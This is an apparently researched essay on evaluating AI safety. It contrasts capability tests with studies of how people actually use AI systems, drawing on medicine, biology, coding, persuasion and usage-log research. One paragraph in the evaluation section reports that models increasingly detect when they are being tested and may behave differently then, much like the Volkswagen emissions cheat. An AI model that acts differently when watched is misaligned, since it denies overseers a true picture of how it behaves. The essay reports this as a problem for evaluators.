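That conclusion slightly understates the value of capability tests. If a boy uses a model to make a fake nude picture of a classmate, the model has done what he wanted, and the girl in the picture never used it. But a tester could have found out in advance whether the model would produce such pictures, and a model unable to produce them couldn't have harmed her. Publicly reported incidents are also a skewed sample, since a fake picture attracts more attention than a patient who followed bad advice.

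### From broken parts to whole systems

The sociotechnical view of AI safety draws heavily on system safety, a branch of engineering. Engineers in industries that handled hazardous materials used to examine each part of a process for ways it could fail and treat the combined checks as an evaluation of the whole process. This worked reasonably well for simple processes in confined settings, but it works less well when software and people can interact in many ways.

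Nancy Leveson, an engineer whose 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World* is a main source for Weidinger and colleagues, argues that accidents can happen even when no part has broken. The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is an example. The lander's legs probably triggered a false touchdown signal as they unfolded, and the software shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The legs had unfolded properly, and the software had responded to the signal as its programmers intended.

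The hospital patient who presses the chatbot's button after the nurse line has closed is in a similar position. Separate tests of the chatbot, the button and the nurses could all miss the problem.

Another source is *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), in which Andrew Selbst and colleagues criticised research on fair algorithms. Computer scientists often draw a boundary around a program, specify what goes in and what comes out, and ignore the rest. This abstraction makes many engineering problems manageable, but Selbst and colleagues described five "traps" that it can create. Three of them matter most here:

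- The framing trap is to leave out the people who act on a program's output. A court's software might predict reoffending equally well for two groups of defendants while judges follow its advice more often for one group.
- The portability trap is to assume that a tool that suits one setting will suit another, as when a hospital for adults lends its chatbot to a children's clinic.
- The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a tool changes the place that adopts it. A hospital may cut its nurse line because it has a chatbot, which makes the chatbot's mistakes more dangerous.

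Selbst and colleagues were writing about fairness before chatbots were common, but the traps also apply fairly well to safety. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) similarly argues that red-teaming mostly consists of prompting the model, and that red teams should also examine the organisation that builds the model and the society that will use it. At the hospital, such a team might try to provoke bad advice from the chatbot, then ask which member of staff would notice it and how soon.

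### Counting evaluations

Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they could find up to October 2023. Of these, 85.6% examined capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023, *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*).

The last two figures may be swapped. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, gives 5.3% for human interaction and 9.1% for systemic impact. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) also puts human interaction below 6% and wider context below 10% as of December 2023. In either order, about six in seven evaluations examined only capability.

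The December figures come from *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024), in which Rauh, Marchal and colleagues extended the search to more than 200 evaluations. They attribute the pattern partly to the assumption that Selbst and colleagues criticised, and partly to convenience, because anyone can send questions to a commercial model and AI researchers know how to build automated tests.

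These percentages are shares of evaluations, not of the work put into them. Suppose 86 capability tests took a week each and 14 studies of people or society took a year each. The studies would make up 14% of the evaluations but almost 90% of the work. The survey is therefore good evidence that studies of context were rare in 2023, but weak evidence about how researchers divided their time. Rauh and colleagues also searched only English-language publications.

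*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It assessed how they covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' coverage was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining for bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but only developers could report with authority on matters such as the source of their training data.

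Reuel and colleagues left out effects on people and society that depend on how someone deploys a model, so we can't tell from their count whether studies of human interaction have become more common since 2023. They reasoned that studying these effects requires knowledge of particular settings, which developers of general models often lack. This is a fair reason to limit a survey, but it also suggests how the effects on the hospital's patients could go untested, if the developer doesn't know the hospital and the hospital assumes the developer has done the tests.

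Even tests that involve conversation often bear little resemblance to ordinary use. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) cites reviews which found that most safety evaluations examine single answers to prompts that researchers wrote. Longer conversations usually came from tests that assumed a malicious user. Neither kind of test represents a lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot every night for three months, and the harm might not appear in any single answer.

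### What can go wrong with studies of use

Studies of people are slow and expensive, and the model may change before they finish. Suppose a hospital follows 2,000 patients for nine months, but the developer replaces the model after six. The hospital's findings on the old model's advice may no longer apply, but its findings about the patients could last longer. If half the patients left out an important symptom, they will probably do the same with the new model.

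Other researchers may also struggle to reproduce the results. Small studies can miss effects that matter across millions of users, and the volunteers are often educated people from rich countries. Weidinger and colleagues describe a trade-off between realism and control. A laboratory experiment can isolate the cause of an effect but may not resemble ordinary life. Observing real use is more realistic but seldom shows what caused an effect.

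A pilot study with few participants can also mislead by showing a benefit that disappears when many people use the system. One job applicant in a town who uses AI to write a better letter may get more interviews, but if every applicant does so, employers may start to ignore letters, and nobody gains.

### What can go wrong with tests of models

Capability tests are usually cheaper, but they can still be expensive. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues report that one run of HELM, a large set of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the others. However, a tester can repeat such a run whenever a developer releases a new model, which isn't possible with a nine-month hospital study.

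Tests also become less useful as models improve, sometimes within months. Developers can speed this up by adjusting their models to score better, whether or not this reduces the underlying problem. The training data may also contain the answers.

A test may not measure what its name suggests. One test of harmful stereotypes measured how strongly a model associated certain pairs of words, but the pairs included harmless ones such as "Norwegian" and "salmon". Rauh and colleagues found that 23% of 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity measured bias through links between gender and occupation. A model could do well on those tests and still insult people for their religion or disability.

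Apollo Research (2024), which evaluates AI models, warned that some developers' safety frameworks relied on tests that did not exist yet or could not produce robust evidence. A developer can't reliably keep a promise to stop at a threshold if it has no good way to tell when a model has reached it.

Perhaps the most troubling objection is that a model may behave differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use. Some Volkswagen diesel cars had software that reduced emissions only when it detected the conditions of an official test. Nobody has to program such a difference into an AI model, since it can learn the typical features of tests in training. An alignment evaluation would then measure how the model behaves in tests, but the developer wants to know how it behaves outside them.

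Weidinger and colleagues recommend that independent evaluators keep some tests secret from developers. This should prevent developers from training models on the questions, but a model can still detect that it is being tested. Researchers who study real use avoid much of this problem because nobody has staged the situation, but any harm they observe is also real.

### Who gets the researchers, and what stops a release

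The two views conflict mainly when time and money are short. Suppose a government institute has ten researchers for a year. They could test whether every major new model can help people with hacking and biological weapons, or they could follow patients at a few hospitals to see how AI affects their care. Someone who fears a rare catastrophe will prefer the tests, and someone more worried about frequent, smaller harms will prefer the hospital study.

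Medicine uses both kinds of evaluation. Drug companies test a new product in the laboratory before giving it to patients, and doctors continue to report side effects after its approval. Such reports helped reveal that Covid-19 vaccines could cause heart inflammation, and officials adjusted their advice for males aged 12 to 17. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues want AI evaluation to work similarly, with findings from real use improving the tests before release. For example, if users keep misunderstanding code that a model writes correctly, testers can start to measure whether the code is easy to read as well as whether it runs.

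The order of these steps limits which results can block a release. Researchers can forecast a model's effects on society, but they can't measure them until many people use it, so requiring those measurements before any release would amount to a ban. Capability tests can come first, and human-interaction evaluation can also begin early, since volunteers can try the hospital's chatbot before patients do. Much of the practical disagreement is therefore about whether a developer or a hospital must run the human-interaction evaluation, and whether a bad result should stop the launch.

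What a safety evaluation examines should depend on the harm. If tests show that a model gives novices substantial help with a dangerous virus and that its safeguards fail, the developer has enough reason to hold it back, because an unnecessary delay of three months would do far less damage than an epidemic. A supporter of sociotechnical evaluation could object that a novice also needs equipment, materials and practical skill, so the tests may exaggerate the danger. Trials with novices could help settle that point, but the developer can run them without releasing the model.

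The hospital's main mistake would be to treat a good test score as permission to launch its chatbot. If volunteers with realistic symptoms often misunderstood the chatbot's advice, the hospital should delay the launch whatever the score.

The two views are hardest to reconcile when a capability test shows a danger but a study of use shows no harm. Suppose a model does very well at hacking exercises, and 500 security firms then use it for six months without incident. A supporter of capability tests could point out that no criminals had access to the model. A supporter of sociotechnical evaluation could reply that restricting access was part of the context and apparently worked. Both would be right, and the developer could reasonably keep supplying the firms without releasing the model to the public.

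## Whether model tests predict what happens when people use a system

A test of a model by itself can be a poor predictor of what happens when people use it, because the test leaves out what the people do. A medical exam, for example, tests only whether a chatbot answers well. When someone asks the chatbot about a medical problem, the result also depends on whether they tell it the relevant details and act on its answer.

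### How 95% can become 34%

Suppose 60% of patients with an emergency give the hospital's chatbot all the relevant facts. The chatbot gives 95% of those patients the right advice, and 60% of those who get the right advice follow it. Only about 34% of all the patients (0.6 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.342) then give the facts, get the right advice and follow it, even though the chatbot is right 95% of the time when it has the facts.

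These rates are invented, but they show which improvements would help most:

| | Patient tells the chatbot what matters | Chatbot answers well | Patient acts on the answer | Everything goes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 60% | 95% | 60% | 34% |
| A perfect model | 60% | 100% | 60% | 36% |
| A chatbot that asks better questions | 90% | 95% | 60% | 51% |
| Better questions and more convincing advice | 90% | 95% | 90% | 77% |

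A developer could make the model perfect and still help only about 2 more patients in 100. A chatbot that asked follow-up questions, such as whether a man reporting heartburn also had arm pain, might do far more good.

More than the calculated 34% of patients may end up in the right place, because some who leave out a symptom will still get the right advice, and others will go to hospital whatever the chatbot tells them. The calculation also treats the three rates as independent, though they can depend on each other. If patients who describe their symptoms carefully also follow advice more often, say 80% of the time, the result rises to about 46%. Evaluators therefore have to follow the same people from beginning to end rather than multiply rates from three separate studies.

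### Patients who leave things out

Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios and asked them what was probably wrong and where to go for help. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a comparison group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but participants using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The comparison group did at least as well as the participants who used the models.

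The resemblance to the 34% in the calculation is a coincidence, because naming a condition and getting care are different outcomes. The models were much worse at choosing where the patient should go than at naming conditions. On their own, they chose correctly in about 56% of scenarios, compared with at most 44% for the people who used them. The gap between models and users was smaller for this decision, which matters more to the hospital, partly because the models were less accurate at it to begin with.

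In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop that Bean and colleagues found largely to participants giving incomplete or misrepresented information. A good doctor expects this and asks questions. Hua and colleagues tested whether more recent models do the same. In July 2026 they gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic four cases written by doctors, each opening with a vague message. In one, a 60-year-old man with upper abdominal pain first writes only that his stomach hurts and he feels sick. Two of the three models began by suggesting home care, and one of those recommended a heating pad and ginger tea, although such pain can come from the heart.

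In 9 of the 12 conversations, which covered four cases with each of three models, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers instructed the models to ask about urgent matters first, this number fell to zero. But the models still didn't always ask the right questions. In one case, a vomiting patient was a diabetic who had skipped an insulin injection, and only one of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply.

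The models did better when the first message sounded alarming. All three answered "chest hurt" with emergency warnings and questions. A man who types "bad heartburn since dinner" is probably closer to the stomach case, because he has already given the chatbot a harmless explanation. Hua and colleagues ran each case only once per model and condition, and used no real patients. Their results show how models start a conversation, but not whether anyone would be harmed.

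Breda and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested the value of better questions on a much larger scale. They randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a symptom checker built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one version the user led the conversation, while the other four interviewed the user before listing possible diagnoses. For users who later reported a diagnosis from a doctor or other professional, the researchers checked whether it was among the system's top five. The four interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led one.

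That is fairly good evidence that developers can get more useful information out of patients without a more capable model. But Breda and colleagues measured the accuracy of the list, not whether people understood it or went to the right place. Even with an accurate list, the man with chest pain could see "heart attack" below "acid reflux" and go to bed.

### Doctors and good advice

People with medical training do not always use good advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer exam-style questions. They then saw an answer and its sources from an AI system based on Llama 4 Scout, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

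Physicians who had been wrong adopted the AI's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right, and physicians who had been right kept their answer 64.6% of the time when the AI was wrong. Physicians who thought a source supported the AI's answer adopted good advice in 77% of cases, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But they resisted bad advice in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support.

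So a hospital can't just try to make patients follow its chatbot more often, because adding reassuring links to every answer may lead more patients to follow bad advice as well as good. The evidence on bad advice comes from only 48 decisions, so the exact rates could easily change in a larger study.

*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions for doctors, describes two randomised trials in which AI improved doctors' performance, but doctors who used it did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Doctors can improve on the AI only if they are right more often than it is in the cases where they overrule it.

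AI can still help people a great deal. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 students diagnosed prepared cases. Those with access to a language model chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. The cases already included the relevant symptoms, so the students only had to choose a diagnosis. A test of the model alone would probably predict results much better for these students than for patients at home.

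### Novices in a biology laboratory

The same problem can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Frontier models have outscored experts on some biology benchmarks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the models' knowledge helps novices in a real laboratory.

Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked for up to eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

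The models may still have helped. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through them. In a later analysis that combined the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

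The range is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core sequence. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge benefit to novices from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

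Novices may have failed to notice wrong answers or known too little to ask good questions. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn from a demonstration. Participants who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

Programming should be a favourable case for model tests, since programmers know their tools and can see whether their code works. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose the tasks for which each programmer could use AI, usually Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code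 editor Cursor.

Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted that the tasks would take much less time with AI.

The people in the trial were unusual because they had worked on the same software for years, so they needed less help than newcomers would. Their projects also had high standards that a model might have no information about. Becker and colleagues warned that AI could still be useful in other settings and that later models might help the same people work faster.

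Later models probably did speed up programmers, although nobody has a good estimate of how much. In a February update, METR (2026) reported results from 57 programmers in a trial that began in August 2025. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten programmers who had taken part in the original study and 4% less for the 47 newcomers. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out a slowdown.

METR calls its new data "only very weak evidence" of how much more AI helped than before. Many programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and the cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI probably helped most.

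Asking programmers directly would avoid this problem, but they might be wrong again. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median estimate was that AI made people three times as fast. The median estimates of its effect on the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered the original trial.

### Persuasion

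Patients and novices often gained little from a capable model, but AI has proved very effective at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026 and later revised) describes four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

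The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, compared with about 13 points for the AI systems.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

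The three-part calculation helps to explain why AI did so well at persuasion. A persuader can supply most of the material itself, so it doesn't need a careful account of someone's symptoms. The person then only has to change a rating or give away a few pence, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to carry out weeks of difficult work.

The system around the model mattered too. The AI normally wrote almost 300 words in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An evaluator who examined only the model's arguments could have missed that the effect depended on how many the system delivered.

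When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. The researchers also offered participants a new bonus, and those who had talked to the AI did not give detectably more. All participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, so a political campaign would probably have more trouble holding a stranger's attention for 14 minutes.

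### Which way the tests err

Model tests overstated the benefits of AI to patients at home and to experienced programmers, and probably overstated the danger from novices in a laboratory. The persuasion experiments show that the effects on people can be large, but they had no comparable model score, so they don't show that a test was wrong.

| Study | Main models | Model without people | Result with people |
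|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | Right condition in 94.9% of scenarios | Right condition in fewer than 34.5% |
| Hong and colleagues | Leading models of mid-2025 | Scores above experts' on some biology benchmarks | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Becker and colleagues | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Impressive scores on coding benchmarks | Tasks took 19% longer |
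| Hackenburg and colleagues | Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | No comparable score | AI changed opinions more than expert debaters did |

Reducing every test score by the same proportion would not predict what happens when people use a system. Dividing every score by three, as the medical study might suggest, would badly underestimate how much a model helps the rheumatology students. The direction of the error also matters. If a biology benchmark exaggerates the danger, a developer may delay a model unnecessarily, but if a medical benchmark exaggerates the benefit, a hospital may launch a chatbot that tells people having heart attacks to rest in bed.

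All of these models were older than the strongest ones of late 2026, and some of the results are more out of date than others. The medical finding probably applies best to newer models, since a better answer can't make up for a symptom that the patient never mentions, and some models of July 2026 still gave advice before asking about other symptoms. But the Google experiment suggests that developers could change this fairly quickly.

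The programming result is the most outdated. By early 2026, many programmers were handing whole tasks to AI agents and working on something else while they waited. The outcome should depend more on the model when the person does less, so coding tests may now predict real use better than they did in early 2025.

The biology result is the riskiest to rely on, because newer models may make fewer mistakes and novices may have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for frontier models. The persuasion experiments used some of the most recent models of the four studies, but a stronger model might not change minds much more, because the advantage seemed to come largely from the amount of information in each conversation.

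### How to design an interactive evaluation

An interactive evaluation examines a whole exchange between a person and a system, and its effect on the person. In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim and colleagues recommend that evaluators begin with what users want and how they work with the system, then trace how the model's behaviour could affect them. For the hospital, evaluators might suspect that when a long answer opens with home-care advice, patients stop reading before the warning about chest pain. They could give some volunteers that answer and others a short question about the pain, and compare how many in each group decide to call an ambulance.

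The scenario should leave the participant to decide what to tell the chatbot. A volunteer who receives a card with the words "crushing pain in the chest and left arm" will probably copy them into the chatbot. Evaluators could instead describe the man's evening in ordinary language, or have an actor play him on video. The hospital would need a different scenario for its nurses, who read the chatbot's recommendations but don't write to it.

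The participants should resemble the people who will use the system. If a third of the hospital's patients are over 70 and many write in a second language, a study of university students could miss the most serious problems. Heart attacks are too unpredictable to study in a laboratory, so evaluators will usually need healthy volunteers, who may be calmer than real patients.

Another AI model can play the patient at little cost, as in some of the tests by Hua and colleagues. This is useful for finding obvious faults and for testing situations that would harm a volunteer. But simulated users can misrepresent real people, especially those from marginalised groups, so evaluators should check some of the results against human participants.

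The comparison group should do what people would do without the system. For the hospital, that might be a web search or a call to the nurse line. If 50% of patients make the right decision with the chatbot, 40% with a web search and 80% with the nurse line, the chatbot is an improvement on the search but not on the nurse. The trouble with METR's second trial suggests that evaluators should run this comparison early, before people refuse to give the system up. They should also run the model by itself on the same scenarios and keep the conversations, to tell whether patients left something out, the chatbot gave bad advice or patients ignored good advice.

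The number of participants needed depends on how small a difference the hospital needs to detect. Evaluators need roughly 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in right decisions from 40% to 50%, by the usual statistical standard. They need about 2,300 per group for the same chance of detecting a rise in dangerous decisions from 1% to 2%. A small study that finds no increase in rare harms is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

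Evaluators should measure what people decide or do, and not rely on what they think of the system. Programmers in METR's study believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. In the persuasion experiments, participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. At the hospital, a patient may be satisfied because he got the reassurance he wanted.

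How long a study should last depends on how quickly the harm could develop. A single conversation is enough to find out whether volunteers recognise an emergency, but finding out whether students gradually come to depend on an AI companion would take months. Researchers can also learn about such slow effects from usage logs and field studies.

A good study of people can make later model tests more useful. If experiments showed that patients make better decisions when a chatbot asks three short questions before giving advice, developers could easily test whether each new model does this. They would still need to repeat the human study occasionally, because a new model might ask the right questions at the end of a message too long for patients to finish.

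## How systems in use can be studied

A developer can test a model carefully before release and still miss a harm that will reach thousands of people. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 100,000 sessions. If testers run 10,000 sessions, they have about a 90% chance of never seeing the problem (0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.905). If 1.2 billion people then each have one session a week, the chatbot will give dangerous advice in about 12,000 sessions a week.

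The testers would need about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing the problem even once. Seeing no cases in 10,000 sessions would rule out, at the same level of confidence, only rates above about 3 in 10,000, so there could still be as many as 360,000 cases a week.

Testers can do far better if they know what to look for. If the bad advice turns up in 1 of 20 conversations with diabetics who have skipped their insulin, 200 invented conversations of that kind should produce it about ten times. But testers first have to think of including diabetics, and the mix of users keeps changing. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, personal requests rose from 35% to 42% of use of Anthropic's Claude chatbot in the roughly three months to February 2026. Tests based on how people used Claude in November would already have been somewhat out of date by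 then.

### Summaries of a million conversations

The developer already has the most direct evidence, which is the conversations themselves. Its staff can't read millions of messages a day, though, and most users would not want them to. Anthropic's answer was a tool called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe in detail. It works in five steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and notes a few features, such as the topic and the language, leaving out private details.
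2. Software gathers conversations with similar topics into groups.
3. Clio discards any group that comes from too few accounts or contains too few conversations.
4. A model writes a title and a summary for each remaining group, and a further check removes summaries that contain private information.
5. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start at "writing" and work down to "writing a dark comedy".

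Anthropic tested its Clio tool on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics it knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final summaries. A run on 100,000 conversations cost only about $49.

In a million conversations with Claude's individual users, the largest category was building websites and mobile apps, at just over 10%. Clio also showed that many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to an automated network that produced spam, and Anthropic banned them. Clio also revealed mistakes by the company's safety filters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful, an error that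 testers probably would not have thought to look for before release.

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. This is probably unavoidable if the company wants to ban anyone, but it means the strongest privacy protections apply when Clio is used for research, not enforcement.

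The same protections make Clio nearly useless for rare harms. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of how to extract private information from this kind of summary, gives a group of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of what Clio would discard. If 30 people in a sample described a heart attack as heartburn, Clio would drop their conversations or merge them into a large, harmless group about indigestion. Clio also analyzes only what people type, so it can't show whether someone who thanked the chatbot and went to bed died overnight.

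One company's records are also a poor guide to another's. Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic usage data shows economic divide* (2025) reports that computer and mathematical tasks made up 36% of Claude's use but less than 8% of ChatGPT's. The 2024 study left out business customers, so it would have missed a hospital's chatbot. Anthropic's later reports include some business traffic.

### Outsiders ask their own questions

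Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026 and described a pilot in which outsiders had used it (Anthropic, 2026). The pilot let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each study roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers wrote a question, Claude answered it for every conversation, and they received the categories of answers with a percentage for each, but never saw the conversations.

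The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people handed Claude work that affected others or was hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. The Oxford group's early results link Claude's behaviour to people's moods. For example, people were more positive when Claude was warm, though cheerful people may also prompt warmer answers.

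These percentages depend on what Claude classifies as hard to undo, and the wording of a question can change them. Anthropic's staff spend weeks rewording their questions. The outsiders couldn't do that because each new set of results needed a privacy review, so they tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that they could read. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that had worked well on it produced misleading categories in the real study. These errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations.

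Anthropic chose the three partners and could review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. It had no other say over the findings, and the contracts allow the partners to publish results that embarrass the company. It altered or removed less than 5% of the categories in each study, mostly because they described how people had got around its safeguards, and it told the researchers which ones. Those terms are fairly generous, but the pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time, and Anthropic has not yet decided whether it can run many more studies like it.

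### Volunteers with a realistic task

Researchers without access to a company's records can recruit their own users. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods for industry, does this in its ARIA programme, under what it calls "controlled real-world conditions". *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot, which examined seven applications from five organisations.

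The applications had to discuss a television series without spoiling the plot, plan a meal around somebody's diet, or plan a trip. These tasks are harmless substitutes for more serious ones. A plot twist stands in for information that an application should keep secret, and an invented landmark for any falsehood that a model states confidently. NIST tested each application with a fixed list of prompts, with people who tried to make it break its rules, and with people who used it normally. Annotators then rated the conversations, and the participants filled in questionnaires.

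NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. The columns cover different applications and tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| How NIST tested | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| People trying to break the rules | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| People using it normally | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

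The fixed prompts made the television guide look about half as risky as it did in normal use, and the meal planner more than twice as risky. This may be partly because the lists were short, with three prompts about television and eight about meals. One of the eight asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better", which few people planning a dinner would request. So the pilot is good evidence against relying on a handful of prompts, but it doesn't show that a long and careful list would fail as badly.

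Participants and annotators also disagreed about risk. Participants rated the meal planner's risk lower than annotators did (2.03 against 3.56) and the television guide's risk higher (5.00 against 3.58). Perhaps fans recognise spoilers that annotators miss, while people on special diets may not know that an ingredient is off limits. Annotators had trouble even with simple rules. In one set of judgements on whether an application had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and couldn't decide 111 times.

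Participants reported in a questionnaire how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, so their answers measure intention rather than what they ate. They also knew they were taking part in a test, and NIST had chosen the task. In September 2026, NIST issued a manual for people who want to plan evaluations of this kind.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Observers who go to a workplace can see problems that nobody thought to put in a scenario. An early and much-cited example is *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), by Beede, Baylor and colleagues, most of them at Google. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Google had built a system that detected this damage in photographs about as well as specialists did. The researchers visited 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses took the photographs.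 Patients there could wait weeks for a specialist to look at them, while the system could give a result in minutes.

The system accepted only clear pictures, and some clinics had no room that the nurses could darken. In the first six months it rejected about a fifth of 1,838 images. Even if the nurse thought the eye looked healthy, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist on another day, which could mean a long journey and lost wages. Some nurses therefore advised patients not to take part in the study. Slow internet connections also held up the queue, and in one clinic a two-hour outage cut the number screened that day from 200 to 100.

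An accuracy test on good photographs would not have shown any of this. If the system accepted only 79% of images and were right about 95% of those, it would give a correct result for 75% of all images.

The visits to the eleven clinics were most useful for finding problems to fix. Eleven clinics are too few to show how common each problem is, and nurses may behave differently with a researcher in the room. Observing a system when it is first introduced can also make it look worse than it turns out to be. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) later followed more than 7,000 patients in Thailand's screening programme and found the system at least as accurate as retina specialists.

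Observers may also notice use that appears in no official record. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, draws on the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. One problem it reports is that employees put work questions to AI services through their personal accounts. A hospital that studied only its own chatbot's records would not learn that a nurse was checking doses on her phone through a personal AI account.

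### More code and few extra releases

An organisation can also measure what it produces. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. According to MIT Sloan's account of the work, downloads did not rise to match.

Measured by code, output therefore nearly tripled, but measured by releases it rose only modestly. The gap may exist because people still have to review the code and decide what is worth releasing, or because much of the extra code was experimental and never meant to be published. The additional releases may also have been minor ones that few people wanted. Totals like these can't show which explanation is right, but observation and interviews can help. A count of releases also misses improvements in quality and treats a small repair the same as a major new version.

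The experts Rao and colleagues consulted worried about the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where data is plentiful instead of where the answer is likely to be. A hospital could easily make this mistake by judging its chatbot on the number of conversations, their average length and satisfaction ratings. These are easy for the supplier to collect, but all three could rise while patients with heart attacks arrived later than before.

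### What reaches an incident database

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI. Editors at the AI Incident Database review cases that people submit, usually with links to news stories. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers cases from the news automatically. These collections are the best public record of what has gone wrong.

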